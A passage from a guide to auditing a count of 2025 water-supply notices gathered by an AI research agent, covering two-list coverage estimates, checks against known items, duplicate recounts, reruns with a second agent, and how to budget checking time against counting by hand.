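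The auditor can also test how much dependence between the lists could change the estimate. Lum and Ball measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 for independent lists and higher if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. The auditor multiplies the estimated number of cases on neither list by this ratio. Lum and Ball's total of 10,000 killings corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4. With that ratio, the estimated number of water notices on neither list rises from 65 to 156, and the total rises to 566. Nobody knows whether lists of water notices depend on each other as much as lists of killings do.

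Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If the colleague searches only in places that the agent neglected, the overlap will be too small. The colleague should compile the second list from sources that cover the whole state, and should choose those sources without looking at the agent's results.

Some researchers prefer not to estimate missing cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collected 602 possible incidents involving AI agents from 17 kinds of source. It warns that duplicates among them cannot be used to estimate how many incidents nobody found, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. This is a good reason not to publish 475 as an exact count. But dependence between sources usually makes the estimate too low, so it is still useful as a rough minimum. Knowing that the agent probably missed at least 95 notices is much more useful to the department than assuming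 it missed none.

### Test the table against known items

An alternative that takes less work is to collect some notices that are known to exist and check how many are in the table. Suppose the auditor collects 30 and finds 24 in the table. Estimated coverage is again 80 percent, though the exact method gives a wide interval, from about 61 to 92 percent.

The result depends on how the auditor chooses the known items. Famous incidents will make the agent look too good, and obscure ones too bad. The auditor can avoid this by picking water suppliers at random and asking each for all the notices it issued in 2025. The suppliers' records should include notices that never received publicity, so this test does not depend on both lists using the web. After its audit, the Bureau of Justice Statistics began to explore a similar combination of web searches and a direct survey of police and other agencies.

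The auditor should not show the known items to the agent beforehand. An agent that receives them as examples will include them, and the auditor will then learn nothing from the test about the rest of the table.

### Recalculate the total

The auditor recounts the rows with an ordinary program. The agent correctly counted 400, but the program finds that seven of them repeat an incident from another row.

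The estimate of 380 already accounts for these seven duplicates, so the auditor should not subtract them again. The random sample contained one duplicate among 60 rows, which means that about seven of the estimated 20 bad rows are duplicates. Removing the seven that the program found leaves 393 rows, of which about 13 are probably bad for other reasons, so the number of real notices is still about 380.

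The same kind of check works on values an agent has calculated. In the NBER trial, a report from Argentina left out the total cost of value-added tax breaks, so the agent added two parts, 10,632,064.4 and 1,311,227.6 million pesos. Its total of 11,943,292.0 million is correct. The agent recorded this step, so anyone can repeat the sum, but a person still has to judge whether the two parts make up the whole.

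Removing duplicates can damage the records. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) compared biomedical datasets built by several research agents and found that some agents dropped the identifiers of the original papers while removing duplicates. In the five datasets from Claude's Research mode, the share of rows with at least one such identifier ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The auditor should therefore ask for the table as it was before the agent cleaned it.

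### Run the search again with another agent

The auditor then gives the department's written definition to an agent from another company and tells it to start from county emergency pages. This agent returns 350 rows, of which 45 match nothing in the first agent's table or the colleague's list. The auditor checks all 45 and finds 20 real notices that both earlier searches missed. The other 25 are duplicates or notices from the wrong year.

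This tests the two-list estimate, which implied that 65 notices were on neither list. The second agent's 20 new notices are compatible with that, but 100 real new notices would have meant that the estimate of 475 was too low. The 305 rows that match an earlier list are weaker evidence, since agents often share errors.

With a third list, an auditor can also estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, which two lists do not allow. Three lists produce seven overlap counts, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns in Lum and Ball's model with a dependence term for each pair. The auditor would need a fourth list to test how well that model fits.

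A higher count in a rerun next year will not necessarily show a trend, because new sources can raise a count by themselves. The program on arrest-related deaths recorded an average of 406 killings by police a year until it began to search the web. It then recorded 496 in 2009 and 689 in 2011. Banks and colleagues found that its coverage had improved over the same period, so the rise does not show that police were killing more people. A department that wants to compare two years has to use the same method for both, or estimate coverage separately for each.

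### The corrected figure

The count formula from the first section, rearranged, gives the corrected figure:

corrected count = reported count × precision / coverage = 400 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 475

Both rates are uncertain. The sample of rows allows between 344 and 396 real notices. Applying the exact method to the 120 matches among the colleague's 150 notices gives a coverage of about 73 to 86 percent. If both were at their most extreme, the total could be as low as 400 or as high as about 540:

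344 / 0.86 = 400

396 / 0.73 ≈ 542

Both errors are unlikely to be that large in the same direction. Treating them as independent gives a range of roughly 420 to 530, which accounts only for chance. If the lists are dependent, the true number is probably higher, and the 20 new notices from the rerun make the lowest values less likely. The department could therefore report "about 475 notices, probably between 420 and 530, and possibly more if small suppliers' notices are hard to find online". The agent's figure of 400 is below this range.

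An auditor who checked only the citations would have made the count less accurate. They would have found that about 5 percent of the rows were bad and lowered the count from 400 to 380. If the true number is 475, the original count was 16 percent too low and the auditor's would be 20 percent too low. The bad rows had partly offset the larger number of cases the agent missed.

### How to spend a small checking budget

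The auditor should first compare the definitions and recalculate the total, because these checks take an hour or two and can change the whole result. How best to use the remaining time depends on which figure the reader needs.

A few rows may affect a sum much more than the rest, whereas every row affects a count equally. Suppose the table also lists the number of households affected by each notice, which adds up to 2 million, and the ten largest notices account for 1.2 million of them. In one of those ten, the agent has copied 30,000 as 300,000. This mistake makes the total 270,000 too high, but a random sample of 60 rows has a 15 percent chance of including that row. The auditor should check the ten largest rows and then take a random sample of the others.

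*Apodex Discovery* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents' logs. It works backward from the final answer to find the steps the answer depends on most, then has other models redo them without seeing the original reasoning.

It also helps to check more rows in groups where errors are likely. Suppose the log shows that 50 of the 400 rows came from pages that failed to load at first. The auditor checks 30 of these and finds six bad ones (20 percent), then checks 30 of the other 350 and finds one (3.3 percent). Simply adding the samples together would give 7 in 60, or 12 percent, which is far too high because the sample contains too many of the risky rows. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

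(50 × 20 percent + 350 × 3.3 percent) / 400 ≈ 5.4 percent

The auditor can then check the remaining 20 risky rows, which probably contain about four more errors.

The auditor next has to divide the time between looking for bad rows and looking for missing ones. A sensible start is a small trial of each, for example with 20 random rows and 20 known items. If one row is bad and five items are missing, the remaining hours should go to searching for missing notices. Checking more rows also brings diminishing returns, because halving the margin of error takes about four times as many rows.

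How much checking the audit needs depends on how the department will use the table. If the department wants to know only whether there were more than 300 notices, the audit can stop after the sample of rows, which puts the number of real notices at 344 or more. If it plans to contact every supplier in the table, someone would have to check the remaining 340 rows, because the three bad rows in the sample imply about 17 others.

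Other agents could do some of that work. *The AI Committee* (Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder, 2025) presents a group of agents that check and repair data collected from the web. After such a repair, the auditor needs a new random sample, because the old error rate applies only to the unrepaired table.

### When it is cheaper to count by hand

The agent costs very little to run, so most of the expense is the auditor's time. The figures in this example are plausible ones, and they assume that it takes five minutes to check a row and ten minutes to find and record a notice by hand.

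| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compare the definitions and recalculate | 2 |
| Check 60 random rows | 5 |
| Compile a second list of 150 notices | 25 |
| Match the lists | 2 |
| Rerun the search and check 45 new rows | 4 |
| Total | 38 |

At ten minutes per notice, compiling all 475 by hand would take about 79 hours. The audit takes 38 hours, roughly half as long, but most of that time would still be needed for a smaller table. A random sample of 60 gives about the same precision whether there are 400 rows or 4,000, and a second list needs enough matches to be useful. A person could compile about 230 notices by hand in 38 hours, so for a table with fewer notices than that, the full audit would take longer than compiling the table by hand.

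A test with 30 known items takes about 5 hours and replaces both the second list and the matching. The audit then takes 16 hours, and the break-even point falls to about 100 notices. However, the range for coverage is much wider.

A manual count can also be wrong, as the WideSearch results for people showed, so a fair comparison would include the time needed to check the manual list. For a few dozen notices, though, a second person can check every row and repeat the search in a day or two, which is simpler than estimating the errors.

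A high error rate is also a reason to start again. If six of the first 20 rows are bad, the auditor has probably learned enough to reject the table. Measuring the error rate more precisely would not make the rows usable. The department would do better to fix the definition, list the state's water suppliers and have an agent or a person check them one by one. This would replace the open search with the kind of closed list the NBER procedure was designed for.
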